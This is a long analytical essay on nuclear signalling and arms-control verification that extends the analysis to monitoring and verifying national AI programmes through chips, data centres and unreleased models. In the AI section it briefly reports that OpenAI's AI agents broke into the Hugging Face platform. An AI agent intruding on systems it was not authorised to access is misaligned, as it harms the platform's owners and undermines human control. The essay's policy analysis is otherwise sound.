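Four years later the United States held a highly visible alert that still puzzled Soviet leaders. Near the end of the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together, and wrote that Moscow might otherwise have to consider acting alone.

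That night American forces around the world moved to DEFCON 3, a raised state of readiness. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, attributes the order to a "cabal" led by the defence secretary, the White House chief of staff, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Kissinger. Nixon did not attend their meeting. So many people had to respond to the order that the news was public by morning.

Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended Politburo meetings during the war, wrote in *Inside the Kremlin during the Yom Kippur War* (1995) that the leaders could not understand why Brezhnev's letter had led to a nuclear alert. They had wanted Washington to restrain Israel and had no plan to send troops. Some proposed mobilising in response, but Brezhnev preferred to do nothing.

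Moscow then accepted a UN force without Soviet or American troops, and Kissinger believed that the American alert had helped. If Israelyan is right, nobody in Moscow intended to intervene, so the alert did not prevent an intervention. But his account is one man's recollection, and American intelligence had good reason to worry because Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. In any case, Soviet leaders noticed the American alert at once because it was public, but they still did not see its connection to their own letter.

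### Able Archer 83

A rival can also mistake routine activity for a message or a threat. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. That year's exercise used a new message format and periods of radio silence. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad, and since 1981 Soviet intelligence had run a programme called RYAN to look for signs of a Western surprise attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow had urgently and wrongly told KGB stations that American bases were on alert.

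According to intelligence records that the State Department published in 2021, Soviet air units in Eastern Europe had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of unusual Soviet activity but did not know how serious it might be, and he advised against raising the American alert level. If he had recommended an alert, each side could have taken the other's precautions as proof of danger, as in Schelling's model of faulty warning systems.

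Historians still disagree about how alarmed Moscow's leaders were. A CIA-led assessment in May 1984 judged that they did not see a real danger of imminent war, but in 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles used Eastern bloc archives to argue in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet and allied intelligence services knew they were watching an exercise.

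The records best support a middle position. Some Soviet air units took serious precautions, but there is little evidence that the Politburo expected an attack. An air force may load weapons because its orders require it to be ready during a NATO exercise, even if nobody thinks war is likely. But such precautions are dangerous even when leaders are calm, because the other side can see the aircraft more easily than it can tell what the leaders are thinking.

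### When a move can carry a message

How much a rival learns from a move depends on how often it sees the same move in ordinary times. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other side is about to escalate. A state about to escalate would make a given move 90 per cent of the time. If the move also occurs in 30 per cent of ordinary weeks, as a change in a ship's route might, seeing it raises the rival's estimate only to 14 per cent. If the move occurs in 1 per cent of ordinary weeks, as flights with nuclear weapons might, the estimate rises to 83 per cent.

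The rival also has to see the move. If it detects such flights only half the time, its estimate falls from 5 per cent to about 3 whenever it detects none. An unnoticed signal can therefore leave the rival less worried than before. Such messages are better suited to states with good intelligence services, and to moves that those services already watch.

Even a rare and visible move works as a message only if both sides understand it the same way. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, write that governments have rarely raised nuclear alert levels since 1962. Yet Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister during both of Nixon's alerts, later recalled that the Americans did it so often that it was hard to know what it meant. Another Soviet diplomat, Aleksandr Kislov, said that Nixon regularly used alerts to exaggerate his intentions, while Moscow usually understated its own.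 A government that hides its real preparations may dismiss a conspicuous alert as being only for show. It may also suspect that a routine exercise is a cover for real preparations. Soviet planners had reason to suspect this, since Soviet forces had used exercises to prepare their invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Making a move more distinctive does not remove this difficulty, because the moves that stand out most from routine are often the ones a state would make before attacking. A private explanation can help, if the sender is willing to give one. In Korea, the limits on the fighting partly took the place of an explanation, since a pilot who turned back at the coast every day showed where his government wanted the war to stop.

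Carson and Yarhi-Milo expect governments to send messages through covert cyber attacks as well. These messages are harder to recognise than the Russian that Americans heard on the radio, because the victim may not notice the intrusion or know who is responsible. Even if it knows both, it still has to tell a warning from ordinary spying.

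## Inspection: how much can be shown without exposing the force

A rival that sees an alert or a covert operation has to guess what it means, whereas inspectors can walk into a base and count the missiles. But inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to make the inspected side easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off. They think it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, although such agreements would save both sides a great deal of money.

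### A minimum and a maximum

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another could inspect it. Inspection must be thorough enough to deter cheating. But if the inspectors learn too much, their government will do better by breaking the agreement and using what they found. No agreement is possible when the inspection needed to deter cheating would reveal too much.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a state would gain *G* by arming undetected and lose *L* if its rival caught it in time. It won't cheat if the chance of being caught is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). The rival's own spies and satellites give a chance *c* of catching it, and inspectors can raise that chance. Let *E* be what the rival could gain by exploiting inspections that raised it all the way from zero to certainty, with smaller increases worth proportionally less. Let *P* be what the rival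 would lose by wrecking the agreement. An agreement is then possible only if

*G*/(*G* + *L*) ≤ *c* + *P*/*E*.

If *G* is 30 and *L* is 10, the chance of detection has to be at least 75 per cent. The table sets *P* at 20.

| Chance that spies and satellites catch cheating (*c*) | Value of what full inspection would expose (*E*) | Highest safe chance of detection | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
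| 0% | 25 | 80% | Yes |
| 0% | 40 | 50% | No |
| 40% | 40 | 90% | Yes |
| 80% | 40 | 100% | Yes, without inspectors |

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection exposed nothing else of military value, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, a rival would see arming begin and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by trying one. Debs and Monteiro had traced preventive war to programmes that a rival might miss. Coe and Vaynman respond that a state could let the rival inspect, unless inspection itself would endanger the state.

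The proof assumes that the rival will act on what it sees. If the rival finds it awkward to punish a cheat, *L* falls. When *L* is 2, the chance of detection has to reach 94 per cent, which rules out the agreements in the first and third rows.

### Iraq's palaces and Britain's empty cupboard

Their first case, which relies heavily on work by Gregory Koblentz, is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. While inspectors searched for banned weapons, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors who investigated it could learn how to reach him. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at sites connected with his security and at his palaces. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

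This explains where Iraq obstructed inspectors better than a general wish to keep enemies guessing does. It also fits Braut-Hegghammer's finding that Iraq tried and failed to prove it had disarmed. The claim that enough inspection would have satisfied Washington is weaker. Coe and Vaynman point out that American-led investigators later settled the question at modest cost, but only after the invasion, when there was no regime left to protect. A government that wanted Saddam gone might also have rejected a clean report from anyone.

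Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused inspection, partly because its military stocks had run so low that ministers feared revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany. This is a real drawback of openness, but Britain was worried about what an ally would see, whereas the model includes only rivals.

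The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three cases, including the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the cases important, but it doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Governments that refuse inspectors can always say they fear spying. Coe and Vaynman also found that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe to accept itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse and look bad. Internal papers are more trustworthy than these public positions. In 1951 the CIA advised against unrestricted inspection because of what it would expose about the United States, although the agency saw no other way to be sure of full Soviet disclosure.

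### When a weapon looks like something harmless

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two features of a technology to explain why some weapons are harder to inspect than others. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. When this is hard, spies and satellites help less (a lower *c*), and inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is widely used, inspectors can learn about much beyond the technology itself (a higher *E*).

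They sorted 24 technologies by these features and compared the results with the history of arms control.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with and without inspectors | Warships, tanks, aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites: almost no agreements |

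Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", and they expect military AI to fall into it. The only agreement they found there was the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspection system.

Their main example is the failure of three rounds of American–Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Moscow wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Washington refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. It was also unwilling to let Soviet inspectors near satellites that its conventional forces depended on. Bad relations can't be the whole explanation, because the same two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979 while the satellite talks were stuck.

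Civilian nuclear plants can also make material for bombs, yet most countries accept inspectors there under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These plants are separate from a country's armed forces, so inspectors learn little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that West Germany had no bomb.

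The pattern is persuasive, though some of its categories contain very few cases. Vaynman and Volpe also count missiles and space technology as different cases before and after about 1970, which could reflect hindsight. A nuclear plant's isolation is also less reassuring to a state that expects the plant itself to be bombed, as Iranian plants were in 2025.

### From Open Skies to the factory gate

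In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a plan to let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union refused, saying the flights would be used for spying. In 1964 it also rejected an American plan to freeze the number of missiles and bombers, with extensive inspection. American officials had privately concluded that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their missile factories either.

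Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers. Each side would check the other by satellite, without inspectors. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the agreement limited silos and submarines.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making a deal possible to check, while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, but by 1970 the missiles were in silos and looked quite different from above. Moscow also had a stronger reason to want a deal by then, since a freeze in 1964 would have left it far behind.

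Satellites were less useful for monitoring the mobile medium-range missiles that the two sides agreed to abolish in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, but dropped the idea after realising that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory.

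The treaty instead put permanent inspectors at the gates of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory made the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. Their first stages were identical but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage inside its closed canister and reveal little else. Moscow later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

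The scanner was only part of the reason the Soviet Union accepted inspectors. When the Politburo discussed inspecting conventional forces in August 1986, the chief of the general staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him because they had decided that much of the army's secrecy served more to spare it embarrassment than to protect the country from attack.

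### Counting warheads under New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Twice a year, the two governments exchanged figures for their missiles, launchers and bombers, broken down by base. They gave each missile an identifying number and told each other when they moved one.

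Satellite images can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. A state with 300 missiles that can each carry one to four warheads could have anywhere from 300 to 1,200. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count its warheads. The host could cover each warhead, so the inspectors saw how many there were but not what they looked like.

Inspecting ten missiles a year is enough to make large-scale cheating risky. If a state had put extra warheads on 20 per cent of its missiles, ten random checks would have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If it had cheated on only 5 per cent, the chance would be 40 per cent in one year and 92 per cent over five. Small violations could go unnoticed for some time, but they would matter less.

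The system broke down before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, objecting to American inspections of Russian nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were supporting Ukraine. *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) reports that Russia also stopped the required exchanges of data, although both sides said they were keeping to the limits. For the treaty's last three years, each side had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was complying.

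### What has replaced it

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump ignored the offer and said he wanted a treaty that included China. The day after New START expired, the Kremlin dismissed a reported plan to extend it informally for six months, saying that any extension would have to be formal (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Both sides had agreed that talks were urgent, but in late September the Kremlin was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

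On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. But Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first.

The United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches and run round-the-clock centres for urgent messages. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests China could join both arrangements. It also raises the more ambitious idea of a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country, which China would probably not exceed even if it loaded every launcher it has.

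Satellites could check much of such a limit if every launcher were counted as loaded. But they could not show how many warheads each missile carried, so the United States and Russia could both add warheads without breaking the limit. Either country might do so just because it suspected the other of adding them.

### Proving that a warhead is genuine

New START's inspectors counted objects on missiles and did not have to establish that each was a real warhead. Under a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to establish this, because a state could otherwise hand over dummies and keep the real ones. The obvious test is to measure the radiation coming from the object, but a detailed measurement can reveal how much nuclear material a warhead contains and how it is arranged. Its owner wants to hide this information from rivals and from anyone trying to build a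 bomb.

An information barrier is a device that makes the measurement inside a sealed box and shows only a green or a red light. It might check that the object contains more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype. Both sides have to trust the box, but the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green, and the host fears that it secretly records the data. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart. The one they take apart must never have been near a warhead. Even a box that works correctly can show green for a dummy that contains enough plutonium.

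In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that avoids recording the secret. It adapts an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Inspectors fire neutrons through the object at a panel of detectors. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a number of counts chosen to cancel the pattern of a real warhead.

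Suppose 300 neutrons would pass through a real warhead at a certain point. The host loads the detector there with 700, so that it reads 1,000 after the test. If the host does this for every detector, they all read about 1,000 for a real warhead, and the inspectors learn nothing about its design. If a dummy lets 400 neutrons through at that point, the detector there reads 1,100.

The host could cheat by loading the detectors to match the dummy. It therefore has to prepare two panels of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which to use on the object and which on a warhead they already know to be genuine. A host that doctors one panel has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection, which falls below one in a thousand over ten rounds.

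Researchers demonstrated the technique in 2016 with metal cubes, but no treaty has yet used it. The inspectors still need one warhead that they know is genuine, which they might get by picking a missile at random from a base. Neither method can find a warhead that a state never declared, so other governments still depend largely on intelligence to find those.

### Accusing a cheat without exposing the source

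A government that discovers a secret weapons plant faces much the same dilemma as one that has a secret weapon. Publishing its proof may show the cheating country which satellite to hide from or which telephone to stop using, but without proof other countries may not believe the accusation. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that an international inspectorate can ease this dilemma by receiving intelligence in confidence and acting on it without publishing it.

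The inspectorate can then visit the site and report its own findings. According to a summary of the paper, Carnegie and Carson found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The IAEA also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, so better protection of secrets may not fully explain the fall.

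An accused state may not be able to see the confidential evidence it has to answer, as Iran complained for years. A government can also pass on false information. In early 2003 the IAEA received papers that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The IAEA protected Iraq from this false claim by checking the papers independently, and soon found that they were forgeries. Inspectors who accept help from spies may also look like spies themselves, which was part of the trouble in Iraq. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both the agencies and the inspectorates but considers it critical to verification.

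Governments have other reasons to keep quiet about violations. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising them can weaken a treaty by showing how common cheating is and by alarming the violator's neighbours. American silence about Israel's bomb fits this explanation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, has a less flattering explanation, which is that Washington avoids confronting violators to keep the arms control process going.

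Russia's breach of the INF Treaty fits more than one of these explanations. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so Washington had only its own intelligence when Russia later tested a banned cruise missile. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 but gave few details, and Moscow replied that there was no proof. American officials described the tests more fully only in late 2018, a few months before the United States began to withdraw from the treaty. They may have withheld the details to protect their sources or to save the treaty. The treaty had no confidential inspectorate, which could have helped them share evidence while protecting their sources.

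## What rivals can and cannot see of an AI programme

Inspectors can learn a lot by counting missiles, because a missile is large, hard to copy and useful only for war. Nothing in an AI programme is as informative to count. A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips to set its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Satellites can photograph the buildings that house the chips, but the weights fit on a few hard discs, and the methods used to produce them may fit in a few pages.

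| What a state can hide | Nuclear missile force | AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it exists | Tests and bases usually reveal it | The big developers are famous, but an unreleased model can stay unknown |
| How much there is | Satellites can count launchers but not warheads | Outsiders can estimate chips but not copies of a model |
| Where it is | Silos are visible, submarines are not | Large data centres are visible, but weights can move over a network |
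| How it works | Most missiles still work if the rival knows | A rival who learns the methods can copy them |
| What it is for | War plans are secret | The same chips can serve customers, do research or attack networks |

States hide their missiles mainly to protect them from attack, whereas AI developers hide weights and methods mainly to prevent copying. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival who stole a model's weights would gain its capabilities without doing the research, which could wipe out years of advantage. A spy who photographs a missile, by contrast, gains only information about the other side's strength. Weights are also easy to carry, since a model with a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

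### Chips, buildings and power

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. The research group Epoch AI put the world total at around 20 million in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings for only about 15 per cent, though it looked only for large sites.

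A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program searching satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

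Many AI developers rent chips, so a rival that knows who owns the chips may not know who is using them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, rents some of its computing power from Google, a competitor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates use separately from ownership. Satellite pictures can show that a data centre is operating, but not whose model it is running.

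### From computing power to capability

People who judge an AI model by its developer's chips are guessing, much as American analysts were when they forecast Soviet missile numbers from factory output. They also have to guess how well the developer uses the chips.

Outside estimates of training compute have often been too high. In March 2025 Anthropic corrected a writer who had assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a note by Willison (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that outside estimates for one training run by Elon Musk's xAI differ tenfold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published some of the company's internal figures. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including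 some that advanced the frontier. By Kaplan's account, better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than extra computing power.

Suppose, for illustration, that analysts can estimate the number of operations a rival uses to within a factor of two, and the efficiency of its methods to within a factor of five. The product of the two determines capability, and it could be anywhere from a tenth of their best guess to ten times it. If that product grows tenfold a year at the frontier, the rival could be up to a year ahead of or behind where they think it is. Even if they knew the number of operations exactly, they could still be wrong by about eight months in either direction.

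Stealing a developer's internal training records might not settle the question either. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. It leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The paper compares the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index that combines many capability tests.

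| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan thinks loss gives a minimum for what a model can do but no maximum.

Governments that regulate by computing power face the same difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had left the incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵.

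Computing power is still informative, because a developer with very few chips can't train and run frontier models on a large scale, however clever its methods. But two developers with the same number of chips may differ greatly in capability.

### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's o1 in performance. Anyone could download its weights. A week later Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion in one day. Many people had expected American spending and limits on chip exports to keep Chinese developers much further behind.

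DeepSeek had hidden very little. It had shown a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it had published a detailed paper on V3, the base model for R1. The paper put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. Its figures for the model's size and data imply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of 10²⁶. So the surprise came less from Chinese secrecy than from a habit of judging capability by spending. The $5.6 million figure then led people to underestimate the full cost of development, because it left out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek had made clear.

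In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that Chinese models have consistently ranked behind American ones in evaluations, but that many people in Washington still suspect China has a secret advantage. Qian thinks they mistake resources for capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but a shortage of advanced chips limits how much of it Chinese developers can use for AI.

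Counting Chinese resources such as chips can also produce estimates of AI capability that are too low. The count misses what Chinese developers can gain from training on American models' answers, reusing methods that others have proved, or stolen secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the American companies closely.

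### Models that outsiders never see

Qian is probably right that anxiety makes the Chinese threat look larger than the evidence supports. But tests of public models can't rule out that a developer has a stronger one it hasn't released, and American developers have such models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* says the news site Axios reported in November 2026, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

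Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the last scored well above the best public Claude. Progress is clearly accelerating when these internal models are included, but someone who looked only at public models could argue that it had not sped up apart from a single jump, as the blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

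Outsiders can sometimes infer a hidden model's capabilities from its results. If an unreleased Claude model helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, the published proof would be evidence of the model's strength, much as seismic readings can be evidence of a nuclear test. But the company could choose not to publish the proof, whereas a country can't prevent an underground test from producing seismic waves.

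Rivals have even more difficulty seeing how a developer uses its models. From above, a data centre full of agents designing the next model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Anthropic says that since August Claude has led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). It also reported more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform. Outsiders know these figures only because Anthropic published them.

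### Developers who are unsure of their own strength

A nuclear state normally knows what weapons it has, as China's leaders did in the 1970s when foreign analysts overrated their missiles. AI developers often know much less about their own models.

The independent evaluator METR spent months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

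Individual models are hard to measure too. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete software tasks that would take a human programmer 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had little left to test its limits with, and adding harder tasks can help only until the next model solves those.

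This uncertainty weakens one remedy for the wars Fearon described, sharing information about one's own strength. Two governments that overrate their own AI systems could each expect to gain too much from a war to accept a settlement. Exchanging secrets would not fully correct them, because neither knows how capable its own systems are.

### Announcing a discovery and withholding the method

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Their statement did not name the affected systems, describe the methods or give exact dates of discovery. They said the flaws were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

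A government that wanted to use such a discovery to read a rival's messages would meet neither of Green and Long's two conditions for revealing a secret capability. Few other sources could replace the messages, and the rival could protect itself by switching to standards that already exist.

But the companies and the US government depend on the same cryptography as everyone else. Revealing in the 1960s how the United States tracked Soviet submarines would not have made its own submarines safer, whereas a warning about weak cryptography protects Americans who act on it. The secret may also not last, since the two companies made their discoveries separately and argue that adversaries could make similar ones.

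Both points can be added to the earlier inequality, in which revealing an irreplaceable capability worth 100 meant an average loss of 90. Suppose the capability is a secret flaw, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival will find it anyway, fix its own systems and attack yours, doing 100 of damage. The average loss from revealing the flaw is then only 36, because the secret would probably have been lost in any case. If the warning gets your own systems fixed in time, it also prevents an average of 60 in damage. Disclosure is then worthwhile even if it does not change the rival's behaviour.

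Green and Long's conditions therefore better explain why the companies withheld the method than why they announced the result. As with stealth aircraft, the companies showed the effect and hid the mechanism, but the announcement still revealed to mathematicians in other countries that there is a method to find.

The announcement may still influence rivals. Foreign governments have learned that unreleased American models can find such flaws. They have some reason to believe it, because both companies are moving their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned, which a bluffer would be unlikely to do. Those governments can't tell how long Washington had the information before they did, or whether its intelligence agencies used it in the meantime. The New York Times has reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government,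 asked both companies to suspend this research. The companies appear to be continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). If so, a rival watching only the American government would misjudge who decides what to reveal.

### What inspectors could check

Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to fall into their "dead zone", where effective inspection would expose too much. Tracking chips is the most promising way to avoid this problem, because chips are easy to tell apart from other goods and few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of those chips. Cooperating governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered building.

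Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that inspectors could be ready to count chips by serial number within a year. Within two years, they could jointly monitor everything that passes through a data centre's gates, as American and Soviet inspectors once did at missile factories. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine several methods, including power meters and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. They found that, without much more research, the technical methods would probably be easy to evade.

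| Measure | What it could establish | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The size of the declared stock | Numbers and addresses |
| Monitoring gates | Whether chips enter or leave | Deliveries |
| Power meters | Roughly how hard the chips are working | The pattern of activity |
| Intercepting data between chips, or having chips keep records | What the chips computed | Weights, data and methods, if the safeguards fail |
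| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Anything the staff know |
| Switching chips off | That nobody is using them | Almost nothing |

The first two measures pose fairly little security risk, but they would fail to detect violations, since a state could break a limit on training using chips that inspectors had already counted. Even a list of addresses can do harm, as Iran's experience shows. Such a list would help anyone planning the kind of sabotage threatened under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed way of deterring bids for AI dominance.

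Intercepting data could detect far more, but it would put inspectors' equipment next to the weights. Baker and colleagues propose to analyse the data inside small computer clusters that both sides have secured, so that inspectors learn only whether the developer kept the rules. The sealed box for checking warheads uses the same idea and has the same problem, which is that both sides must trust the box. A leak would also matter more than in a warhead inspection, because anyone who copied a model's weights could run them on any suitable chips, while someone who learned a warhead's design would still need plutonium.

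*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to switch off chips when inspectors can't be sure what they are doing. Inspectors would then check that the chips stay off. This reveals almost nothing about the operator's work, but the owner loses the use of very expensive equipment. The draft also allows different verification methods at sites that matter to national security. That makes it easier for a government to sign, but if the checks there are weaker, the government would be most tempted to cheat at those sites.

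METR's work at Anthropic shows the trade-off on a small scale. Anthropic gave METR access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. An American reader may accept that arrangement, but a Chinese official would have to trust an American evaluator's account of evidence that an American company had removed.

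### Hidden sites

Inspections of declared sites are only as useful as the search for undeclared ones. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation at a declared site and a 30 per cent chance at a hidden one, a cheat will use the hidden site, so the chance of detection is 30 per cent.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would struggle to conceal a site with 100,000 H100s, but they can't rule it out. They estimate that roughly a million of the chips already made may be unaccounted for, and tracking new chips would not help to find these. An underwater data centre is one conceivable hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites watching shipyards and cable-laying vessels would probably detect one during construction, and that a state could cheat much more easily in other ways.

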